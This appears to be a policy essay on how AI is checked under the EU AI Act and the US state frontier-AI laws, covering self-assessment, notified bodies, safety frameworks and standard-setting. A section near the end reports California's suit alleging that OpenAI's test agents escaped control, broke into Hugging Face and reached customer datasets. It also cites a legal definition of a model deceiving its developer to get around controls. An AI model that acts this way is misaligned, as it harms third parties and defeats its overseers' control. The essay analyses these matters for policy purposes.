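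*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes hiring systems among those that notified bodies evaluate, but Article 43 leaves their assessment to the provider. The July amendment also introduced a list of codes for the kinds of AI a notified body may assess, with codes for biometrics and regulated products but none for hiring. The provider of the CV tool can pay a consultant for a second opinion, but it can't get a notified body's certificate under the Act.

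Under the AI Act, AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment under its own law. Legislators wrote those laws with other hazards in mind, so a mechanically harmless product could contain harmful AI and escape the high-risk rules. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, examine this gap and conclude that the classification doesn't take proper account of risks specific to AI.

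Besides giving a presumption of conformity, harmonised standards let a biometric provider that applies them in full do without the notified body, and some product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice. If the standard on risk management lets the provider set its own limit on acceptable risk, the same company could then choose the limit and be the only one to check it. The Commission could prevent this by publishing the standard with a restriction on the clauses about acceptable risk, where the value question arises. Biometric providers would then need a notified body for that part.

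### The provider's own check

AESIA (2025) reproduces the procedure for self-assessment, Annex VI of the Act, in its guide to conformity assessment. It takes up less than half a page. For the CV tool it would go like this:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It would look, for example, for a written test procedure and a process for reporting incidents.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The documentation includes the ten-point limit, the six-point gap and the provider's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.
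3. It verifies that the way it designed and built the tool, and its monitoring after release, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database.

The assessment under Annex VI consists of reading the results of tests the provider has already run under Article 9, and it doesn't require new ones. Annex VI also doesn't require the people who read the file to be different from those who built the tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) breaks the assessment into questions such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the provider has drawn up technical documentation. A reviewer can answer both by finding a file. The list also includes whether the datasets were of high quality, which takes judgement, and the person making that judgement works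 for the company that wants to sell the tool.

Any substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Suppose the CV tool retrains every month on recruiters' decisions, and the provider's file states from the start that the gap may be anything below ten points. The gap could then widen from two points to nine without a new assessment.

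One good reason for self-assessment is that the provider knows the system best. Another, which Verma and colleagues note, is that internal audits let developers improve a system while they are still building it. But they add that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight. They want mandatory third-party audits, repeated over a system's life and with affected communities taking part. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that would presumably gain business from such audits. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the paper offers no measurements of how well self-assessment works.

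### What a notified body would add

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without going back to Parliament for a new law. Under Article 43 it has to consider how effective self-assessment has been and whether notified bodies have the capacity. If it did so for the CV tool, the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what would happen:

1. The provider applies to a notified body and declares that it hasn't lodged the same application with another one.
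2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17, and gives reasons.
3. It examines the technical documentation of the tool itself. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
4. It may ask for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
5. If all other reasonable means have failed to settle whether the tool conforms, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters.
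6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the training data was at fault, the provider has to retrain the tool before applying again.
7. It audits the provider periodically, and may run further tests of the tool when it does.

A notified body therefore tests the tool itself only if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. This is still much more than Annex VI requires. The body could catch a provider that invented its test results or wrote down its ten-point limit after seeing the six-point gap.

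A notified body would find it harder to reject a limit that is honest but lax. In principle it could refuse a certificate because ten points is too many, but, like any authority, it would have no figure to cite, and a provider that had followed a harmonised standard on risk management would claim the presumption of conformity.

A notified body may also miss tests that the provider skipped. If the provider releases 20 versions of the tool in a year and skips the bias test for two of them, an auditor who picks five releases at random has a 55% chance of missing both. With ten releases, the chance is still about 24%. Experience matters because an auditor who knows to pick releases that went out just before a deadline is more likely to find a skipped test.

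### Supply and payment

Article 43 depends on having enough assessors, and they are becoming available late. The codes that member states need to designate notified bodies date only from the July amendment. NANDO, the EU's public database of notified bodies, lists each one with the laws it covers, but the current total is a poor guide to whether there will be enough in 2028, when the duties for regulated products begin to apply.

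To fill the gap, the amendment lets notified bodies that already work under the product laws assess AI in those products, as long as the authorities have checked their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body with long experience auditing lifts or pressure vessels may still know little about machine learning.

Providers choose and pay their notified body, which gives it a reason to avoid displeasing them. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised this arrangement. The amendment partly changes it for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and that need outside assessment. The Commission becomes responsible for assessing these systems and passes the work to a notified body, which it can dismiss for poor work, but the provider still pays the fee. Experiments in other industries offer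 evidence on who should select and pay auditors.

### Certifying a company and assessing a product

A company may also advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the organisation. A certification body usually reviews the documents first, then visits to see whether staff follow them, and returns every year for a shorter audit until the certificate expires after three years. The auditors may ask for the records of the CV tool's bias test as an example of how the company works, but they don't decide whether the tool is fit for sale.

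ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that audit management systems, for instance on what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. This should make it harder to sell certificates after a cursory audit, but the audit still doesn't test the company's products.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that an organisation can comply with ISO standards and still deploy a system that is biased or unsafe where it is used. He compares AI with aviation, where each aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Under his proposal, each deployment would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and could go ahead only if the lowest score reached a threshold set by the jurisdiction. The formula needs work because risk, as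 he defines it, rises with expected harm, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily unless the scale were reversed. The more useful part is that a public authority would set the threshold, which the European drafts leave to the provider, though Saparning doesn't explain how the authority would choose it.

Annex VII falls between the two kinds of certificate. The notified body approves the company's system and examines the file of each product, so it should notice if a well-run company has documented a product badly. But it may never handle the product itself, and this was the weak point in the best-known failure of the European model.

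### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) supplied silicone breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. European law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm separate from the TÜV company mentioned above. The paperwork described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this when they visited the factory in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had instructed staff to hide the evidence from TÜV Rheinland's auditors, and a French court sentenced him to prison for fraud.

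Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and had announced every visit. It did not look at PIP's business records or have the implants tested. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown which silicone PIP was buying.

In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. The directive then in force said that it "may" pay unannounced visits, and the Court read this as optional. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also found that the notified body's role was meant to protect patients, and left it to national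 law whether they could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. French appeal courts have since found TÜV Rheinland negligent in cases brought by other women.

A notified body must act on evidence of a problem but doesn't have to look for any, so the duty works only if someone else sends in a warning. Patients, surgeons or competitors can do this for a medical device. For the CV tool, someone outside the company would first have to see the selection rates.

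The law on medical devices was already changing before the judgment. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits, and the Medical Devices Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2017, made them compulsory. A notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years it must also carry out an unannounced audit and test a sample of the devices. As a general rule, the same lead auditor may not audit one manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

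Notified bodies had to apply for designation again under the stricter criteria of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and only about twenty had been designated when it began to apply in May 2021. In 2023 legislators gave manufacturers several more years to move older devices to the new rules, largely because notified bodies couldn't keep up with the work. The AI Act's legislators knew about these delays, which probably explains some of their preference for self-assessment.

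Annex VII is harder to explain. It requires "periodic audits" without setting a minimum frequency, doesn't mention unannounced audits, and allows but doesn't require the notified body to carry out additional tests during an audit. On these points it resembles the directive in the Schmitt case more than the regulation that replaced that directive. Medical devices that contain AI still get the stricter treatment, because their providers follow the procedure in the medical device rules, but biometric systems don't.

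### Volkswagen and the limits of a numerical cap

A hard limit would not necessarily have prevented the PIP case, because manufacturers can cheat on hard limits too. In the United States, a car could emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, a substantive requirement that anyone with the right equipment can verify. Volkswagen's diesel cars met it in the laboratory because the company had installed software that recognised the pattern of an official test and switched the emission controls to full strength. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

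Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Even without cheating software, manufacturers could tune an engine to do well under the test conditions. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia study, looked at fifteen new diesel models and found that their average emissions on the road were about seven times the European limit. The EU later added road tests to its own procedure.

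PIP and Volkswagen both knew when the check would come and what it would cover. If an authority capped the CV tool's gap at five points and always tested it on the same thousand CVs, the provider could game its check too, by tuning the tool to those CVs. Using CVs the provider hasn't seen would help, and it would help just as much when an assessor verifies a limit the provider set itself.

These cases are of limited use in the argument about neutral standards. Nobody disputed that industrial silicone was unacceptable in an implant, and Volkswagen's managers weren't defending a different view of clean air. Both companies broke a rule and hid it, but hollow compliance doesn't require deceit. The diesel models that did well in the laboratory without cheating software are closer to that, but they were subject to a numerical cap rather than a neutral standard.

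A case report can show that a failure is possible and how it came about. The PIP case shows that an approved quality system and eight visits don't guarantee the contents of the product. But a case report can't show how often such failures happen. Notified bodies have certified a very large number of devices, and an investigator who starts from a scandal doesn't count the frauds that auditors prevented or those that nobody has found yet. A case report is also poor evidence for any particular alternative. American officials inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and warned the company about its manufacture of saline implants, but this doesn't show that government inspectors are better than TÜV Rheinland, because it was a single inspection of a different product before the main period of the fraud.

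### Acting against a tool that complies

Once the CV tool is on sale, market surveillance authorities can check it regardless of the provider's self-assessment. According to the European Commission, they can monitor systems remotely and access documentation, data sets and source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain the documentation, though since the July amendment they request it through the market surveillance authority.

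The European Commission's *Article 79* provides for an evaluation if the authority thinks the tool presents a risk. If the tool breaks the Act, the authority can demand corrections or have the tool withdrawn or recalled. The presumption of conformity doesn't prevent this, and an authority that has to rebut the presumption could start with the selection rates from employers' logs.

All of that helps against a provider whose file is false or incomplete, but the important provision for hollow compliance is Article 82. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 82*, an authority can act when it finds that "although a high-risk AI system complies with this Regulation", it still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must first consult the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights. It then requires the provider or another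 responsible company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 82* adds that the provider must correct all the affected systems it has put on the market.

The authority could use this against a six-point gap that is within a properly documented limit of ten, but it would have to decide that the gap is too large. For that decision, the Act borrows a definition from general product law, under which a product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. This time a public official judges what is acceptable. Laux and colleagues wanted somebody legitimate to make such decisions, and a national authority that consults an equality body is a better candidate than the company selling the tool.

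The weakness of Article 82 is that it works only if someone notices a problem. An authority has little reason to review a compliant tool, and rejected applicants see only their own rejection, not the selection rates. No one has been able to use Article 82 on a hiring tool, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Other EU product laws contain similar clauses, but they mostly concern physical safety, where an official can point to an injury.

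An order under Article 82 is also a weak deterrent. A provider that complied with the Act has presumably committed no offence, so it could be fined only for ignoring the order. In the earlier example, closing the gap cost the provider €200,000 more than it brought in. If the provider puts the chance of an order at one in ten, waiting has an expected cost of €20,000, plus any sales lost to the publicity. Most companies would wait. The first order might still change that calculation for other providers, because if an authority told one provider to get its gap below three points, the others would have a specific figure to go by.

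## Transparency rules that hold AI developers to their own limits

Neither the AI Act nor the European standards set a limit for the CV tool. For the most powerful AI models, the European Union and three American states have tried applying the hybrid rule from the CV example to harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer writes down which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, and the rules then hold the developer to what it wrote.

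Developers set these limits in a document called a *safety framework*. For example, a framework might state that if a model breaks into a simulated company network without help in at least five of ten attempts, the developer may sell it only with a filter that blocks hacking requests. Anyone with the test results can check whether the developer followed this rule.

### The European Code of Practice

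*General-purpose models* can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk", but the Act explains only briefly how. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that gives the details. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of its Safety and Security chapter describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

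A developer may show compliance without following the Code of Practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code creates no presumption of conformity. From 2 August 2026, according to the same overview, the Commission can demand information, get access to models or order recalls.

A developer that signs the chapter must write a framework and, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, reassess it at least every twelve months. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The main reader is therefore a regulator. The public gets only summaries, and only when publishing them would help to assess or reduce the risk.

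Commitment 4 covers the limits. In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria", determining whether the model's risks are acceptable, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. The criteria should normally be measurable levels of ability, with a safety margin. The margin matters because tests are noisy. If the limit is five successes in ten attempts, a model that really succeeds half the time would score four or fewer in 38% of tests, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was below the limit. If the developer acts at three successes instead, this happens in about 5% of tests.

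But the Code doesn't fix the limit. If one developer sets its limit at three successes and another at eight, and both have a model that succeeds six times, the first has to add the filter and the second can sell without it. An earlier draft would have left less to the developer. LexisNexis reports that the third draft, of March 2025, removed key performance indicators and asked providers to define for themselves when a risk becomes acceptable.

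The Code has one check on lax limits that is outside the developer's control. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. METR (2025) reads the first commitment, to adopt a state-of-the-art framework, as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice. If most developers act at three or four successes, the AI Office could tell a developer acting at eight that it has fallen behind. As with the draft standard on risk management, this works only if the developer's competitors are careful.

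Commitment 8 is about who is responsible. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, names four responsibilities that a company must allocate:

- *Risk oversight* usually belongs to a committee of the board.
- *Risk ownership* belongs to the managers whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- *Risk support and monitoring* belongs to somebody like a chief risk officer, who helps those managers and watches them.
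- *Risk assurance* belongs to an internal auditor, who checks the rest.

The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The AI Office can check that someone is assigned to each role and, with more effort, whether the risk officer has a budget. It would have trouble proving that a culture was unhealthy before something went wrong. Michael Power would probably expect companies to draw up an organisation chart quickly but take much longer to develop a healthy culture, if they did so at all.

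### California, New York and Illinois

California, Illinois and New York require some AI developers to publish a framework. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the laws apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws concern *catastrophic risk*, which California and Illinois define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's amended law uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definition also requires that the model do one of a few things, such as help to make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's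 control.

These figures determine which risks a framework has to cover, but they don't limit how likely such an event may be. The laws have no rule on whether a developer should go ahead if it puts the chance at one in a thousand a year, or at one in fifty.

California's SB 53 came first, in 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The legislature noted in the same text that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly added a duty to comply. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments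 and their results.

A developer can still change its limit. If the model in the example succeeds six times, the company could raise the threshold from five to eight, sell the model without the filter, and publish the new framework up to 30 days later with a justification. SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be good. The release report would probably reveal the change, because readers could compare its results with the old threshold on the company's website. But the company may redact the report or the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

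New York's RAISE Act requires almost the same framework, but the version on the New York State Senate's website requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Substantial differences may come later, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

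Neither California nor New York requires an outside check. The law firm Akerman calls the approach "buyer beware" and notes that the two states have no clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. An analysis for the California Assembly lists independent audits starting in 2030 among the provisions that legislators dropped from SB 53 to address opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that New York's legislators also removed a requirement to use outside evaluators after fierce opposition.

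Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, under which each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must get unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The frameworks that Illinois requires are also due only in 2028, so the first audit reports are more than a year away.

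An Illinois auditor could catch a developer that sold the model without its promised filter, which would be policy-practice decoupling. But the auditor would have no grounds to object to a developer whose written policy is to act only at eight successes, as long as it follows that policy.

### Which breaches an outsider can prove

| Rule | Breach that documents can prove | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
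| Code of Practice | No framework; no model report before release; a responsibility that nobody holds | Whether the limits are strict enough and the framework is state of the art |
| SB 53 | No published framework; no release report; a release that broke the published threshold; a change without a justification | Whether an incident was serious enough for the developer to report it |
| RAISE Act | The same | Also whether a description is detailed enough |
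| SB 315 | The same, plus a missing or unpublished audit | Also whether a lapse was small enough for "substantial" compliance |

The Code is the only one of the four under which a lax limit can itself be a breach. To prove such a breach, the AI Office would have to judge what is safe. The state laws instead call for judgements about how serious an incident was, how clear a text is or how far a company strayed from it.

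The state laws' duty to comply also has the side effect of rewarding vague frameworks, because a promise of "five out of ten" is much easier to break than one of "appropriate safeguards for concerning abilities." New York's "in detail" requirement works against this incentive, as does the Code's preference for measurable criteria. California's law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject.

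### What the scores show

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their main model, including its training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, the opposite of what we would expect if publication pressured companies to disclose more. Companies were most opaque about the data and computing power they used for training. Stanford (2025), which publishes the index, describes three clusters among the 13 companies, at around 75, 35 and 15 points. IBM scored highest.

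The fall in scores is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that in 2025 the researchers updated their questions for the first time and also scored some new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The new companies can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but the new questions may explain part of it. The spread between companies is more informative. Companies in the same market, under much the same pressure, differed by 60 points, and the researchers concluded that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to value it.

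The 2025 index came out in December of that year, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect. It can't show whether the American laws work, but it is a useful baseline for judging them. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could score well while releasing a dangerous model.

Ratings of the frameworks themselves come closer to measuring their quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or defined when they would pause development.

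The researchers also calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 52%. A common standard could therefore demand much more than even the best company does now, using only practices that some company has already tried. The remaining 48% would require practices that no AI company had, and some of them may not suit AI. For example, aviation has decades of accident data from which to set a numerical limit, but nobody has such data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

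The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, instead had a panel of experts grade eight companies on safety more broadly for its winter 2025 index. The best grade was a C+. Both organisations want stricter rules, and someone with other priorities would weight the criteria differently. But the criteria are public, so a company can show where it disagrees.

None of this shows that required disclosure improved practice. The frameworks existed before the laws, and no published study appears to have scored the same companies on the same criteria before and after January 2026. Disclosure has made some things more visible. SaferAI, for example, could score companies' frameworks only because they were published. But the most serious known failure of 2026 happened at a company that state law required to comply with its own published framework.

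### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its test agents broke into Hugging Face. The opening page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws of general application, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53.

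Part of the case concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. This is close to a claim that OpenAI broke published commitments, but the legal wrong is misleading the public. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff generally need only show that people were likely to be deceived. SB 53 also bans false statements about a developer's framework, but it excuses statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

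The other part rests on a general duty not to endanger the public. The claim is public nuisance rather than negligence, so "duty of care" describes it only loosely, but it requires the same sort of judgement. The court has to decide whether OpenAI's experiments interfered unreasonably with rights the public shares, and therefore how safe is safe enough, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. If Bonta wins, the court could order specific precautions, which would be substantive requirements.

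SB 53 may have been a poor fit for California's suit against OpenAI. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but three of the law's four definitions of the term require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents got into five customer datasets, which falls far short of that. The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the July attack qualifies. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, since the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

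The penalties differ too. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents counted as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. But courts may count a violation for every person a company misled, which could make the total vastly larger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity.

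According to Bonta, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. It took a subpoena to get the larger number, and Bonta complains that OpenAI still refuses to give details. SB 53 would not necessarily have revealed the undisclosed incidents, because its narrow definition excludes most minor escapes and the state keeps the reports it receives confidential. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names.

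No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If that is right, it would help OpenAI answer the charge that it was unusually careless, but it would also cast doubt on the idea that each lab can safely set its own limits.

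### Who should set the limit

The best argument for letting developers set their own limits is that knowledge changes quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS describes how Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos in April 2026 after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A limit a legislature wrote in 2024, perhaps on whether a model could write simple malicious code, would have been useless by then. CSIS adds that the existing voluntary frameworks weren't designed for such a model either, but a company can rewrite its framework in a week.

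Nearly everyone agrees that 50 deaths are unacceptable, but nobody knows how a score of six out of ten translates into a chance of real attacks, so the difficulty here differs from the one with hiring tools. Coglianese and Lazer's case for making firms plan fits this situation well, but it doesn't justify letting a developer decide how much risk to impose on others, since the developer earns the revenue from an early release and shares the damage with everyone else.

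Critics also worry that competition will weaken the limits. In the example, the developer that acts at three successes has to add a filter, which will sometimes refuse legitimate requests from security professionals. Those customers may move to the developer that acts at eight. The stricter company then has a reason to loosen its limit, and SB 53 lets it do so if it publishes a justification. A common limit would remove that pressure, but it could be wrong for every developer, and a legislature would be slow to correct it. A regulator that can make its own rules, as New York's new office can, might manage this better if it can hire people who understand the tests.

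Companies' positions have also shifted. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI had opposed the law, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it reversed its position in August 2026. The Daily Herald reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which makes audits compulsory. A company that has just had a public failure has a reason to sound cooperative, and it may also prefer a rule that binds its rivals to one it follows alone. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI's call to "expand safeguards". This could mean a common limit, but it could equally mean more reporting against limits that each company still chooses.

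## How the European standards were negotiated

Sunstein's argument, applied to standards, implies that leaving limits open makes agreement easier, so JTC 21 should have agreed most readily on its most procedural drafts. Its record only partly fits this prediction. The first standard it finished, on quality management, requires written procedures and sets no limit on harm, but the draft failed its first vote.

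### Three years to the first standard

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and wanted them by 30 April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that they had found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together. By April the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) was telling readers to expect delays.

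National standards bodies normally vote on a European standard twice, first at the public enquiry and then in a formal vote after the committee has revised the draft. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened this for AI. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two measures:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see them afterwards for final comments.
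- If the vote at the enquiry was positive, the standard could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

The boards wanted the standards by the end of 2026 and described the measures as exceptional and temporary. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC. A committee that was slow to write the standards could then have delayed those duties until a final date. Legislators chose fixed dates instead.

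The quality management draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, and the vote closed in late January. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft fell short both on the number of countries in favour and on the share of the population they represented. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and the experts set aside five days in London in March to go through the answers still in dispute.

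Because the January vote failed, the first AI Act standard could not be published without a second vote by national bodies. That vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal in time for it to apply from 14 October. With a few more votes in favour in January, JTC 21 could have published the original text and left all 1,288 comments for a later edition.

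### Did the procedural drafts finish first?

The enquiry dates in the table come from CEN's catalogue entries *prEN 18286* (2025) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), except the one for bias, which comes from Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists which drafts were unfinished in July.

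| Subject | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry from October 2025; published in July 2026; cited in October 2026 |
| Logging | Enquiry from May 2026; not yet cited |
| Risk management | Draft for enquiry dated May 2026; German comment period closed on 11 November |
| Bias | Enquiry from October 2026 |
| Human oversight | A separate draft, still in development in July 2026 |

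The committee finished the standard on company procedures first, and the one on bias went to public comment a year later. This order roughly fits the theory, but other things could have produced it.

The quality management standard probably moved faster in part because its drafters had a ready template. ISO first published ISO 9001 in 1987, auditors and companies know its structure well, and JTC 21 could also adapt clauses from ISO/IEC 42001. The risk management drafters had a template too, the ISO standard for medical devices, but they didn't finish their working draft until December 2025. That template was made for physical harm to patients, and the committee had to extend it to fundamental rights, where it had much less to copy. The difficulty of the subject therefore probably explains part of the difference as well.

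Logging is harder to fit into the theory, because logging rules are almost purely procedural. The logging enquiry still began more than 15 months after the February 2025 due date in CEN's catalogue, while the quality management enquiry began only seven weeks after its due date.

The delay to the logging standard could still fit the theory. In February 2026 the draft also covered transparency and human oversight, and these harder subjects may have held up logging, the easy one. The committee later split the draft into three, and the part that went to enquiry in May covered only logging. But logging also depended on an international standard whose drafting ISO/IEC led, and that text was itself at enquiry until February 2026. The public documents don't show which of these caused the delay.

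According to DIN's project page, the bias project began on 21 August 2024, 15 months after the Commission's request. It then took about 26 months to reach public comment. The late start explains some of the delay, but the committee may have started late because nobody was keen to take on the subject.

EN 18274 describes the competences of professional AI ethicists, including a strong understanding of European values, and is much more openly about values than a quality management standard. According to ETUC, members approved it with comments at about the time the quality management draft failed. It gives nobody a presumption of conformity, so a company that dislikes it can ignore it. People may find it hard to agree on texts with legal consequences, whether or not those texts mention values.

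None of these comparisons tests the main claim very well, because none of the drafts seems to set a limit on harm. To find out whether leaving the limits open made agreement possible, we would want to see whether a similar draft failed when it proposed a limit, such as a five-point cap on the gap in interview rates. There is no public record of JTC 21 trying this.

Besides disagreement, the drafters had another reason to leave out limits. The Commission reviews drafts against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and one item is that a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A committee that set a five-point cap to define acceptable risk under Article 9 would arguably be interpreting the law. Even a committee whose members all wanted the cap might have left it out for fear that the Commission would refuse to cite the standard.

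### Who took part

A standards committee reaches consensus when no important group keeps up its opposition, even if not everyone votes yes. How much agreement this shows depends on which groups were there to object.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct asks participants not to reveal who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched online for people who said they were involved, often on LinkedIn, and interviewed more than ten people active in AI standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* gives the results for the 143 people it found:

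| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

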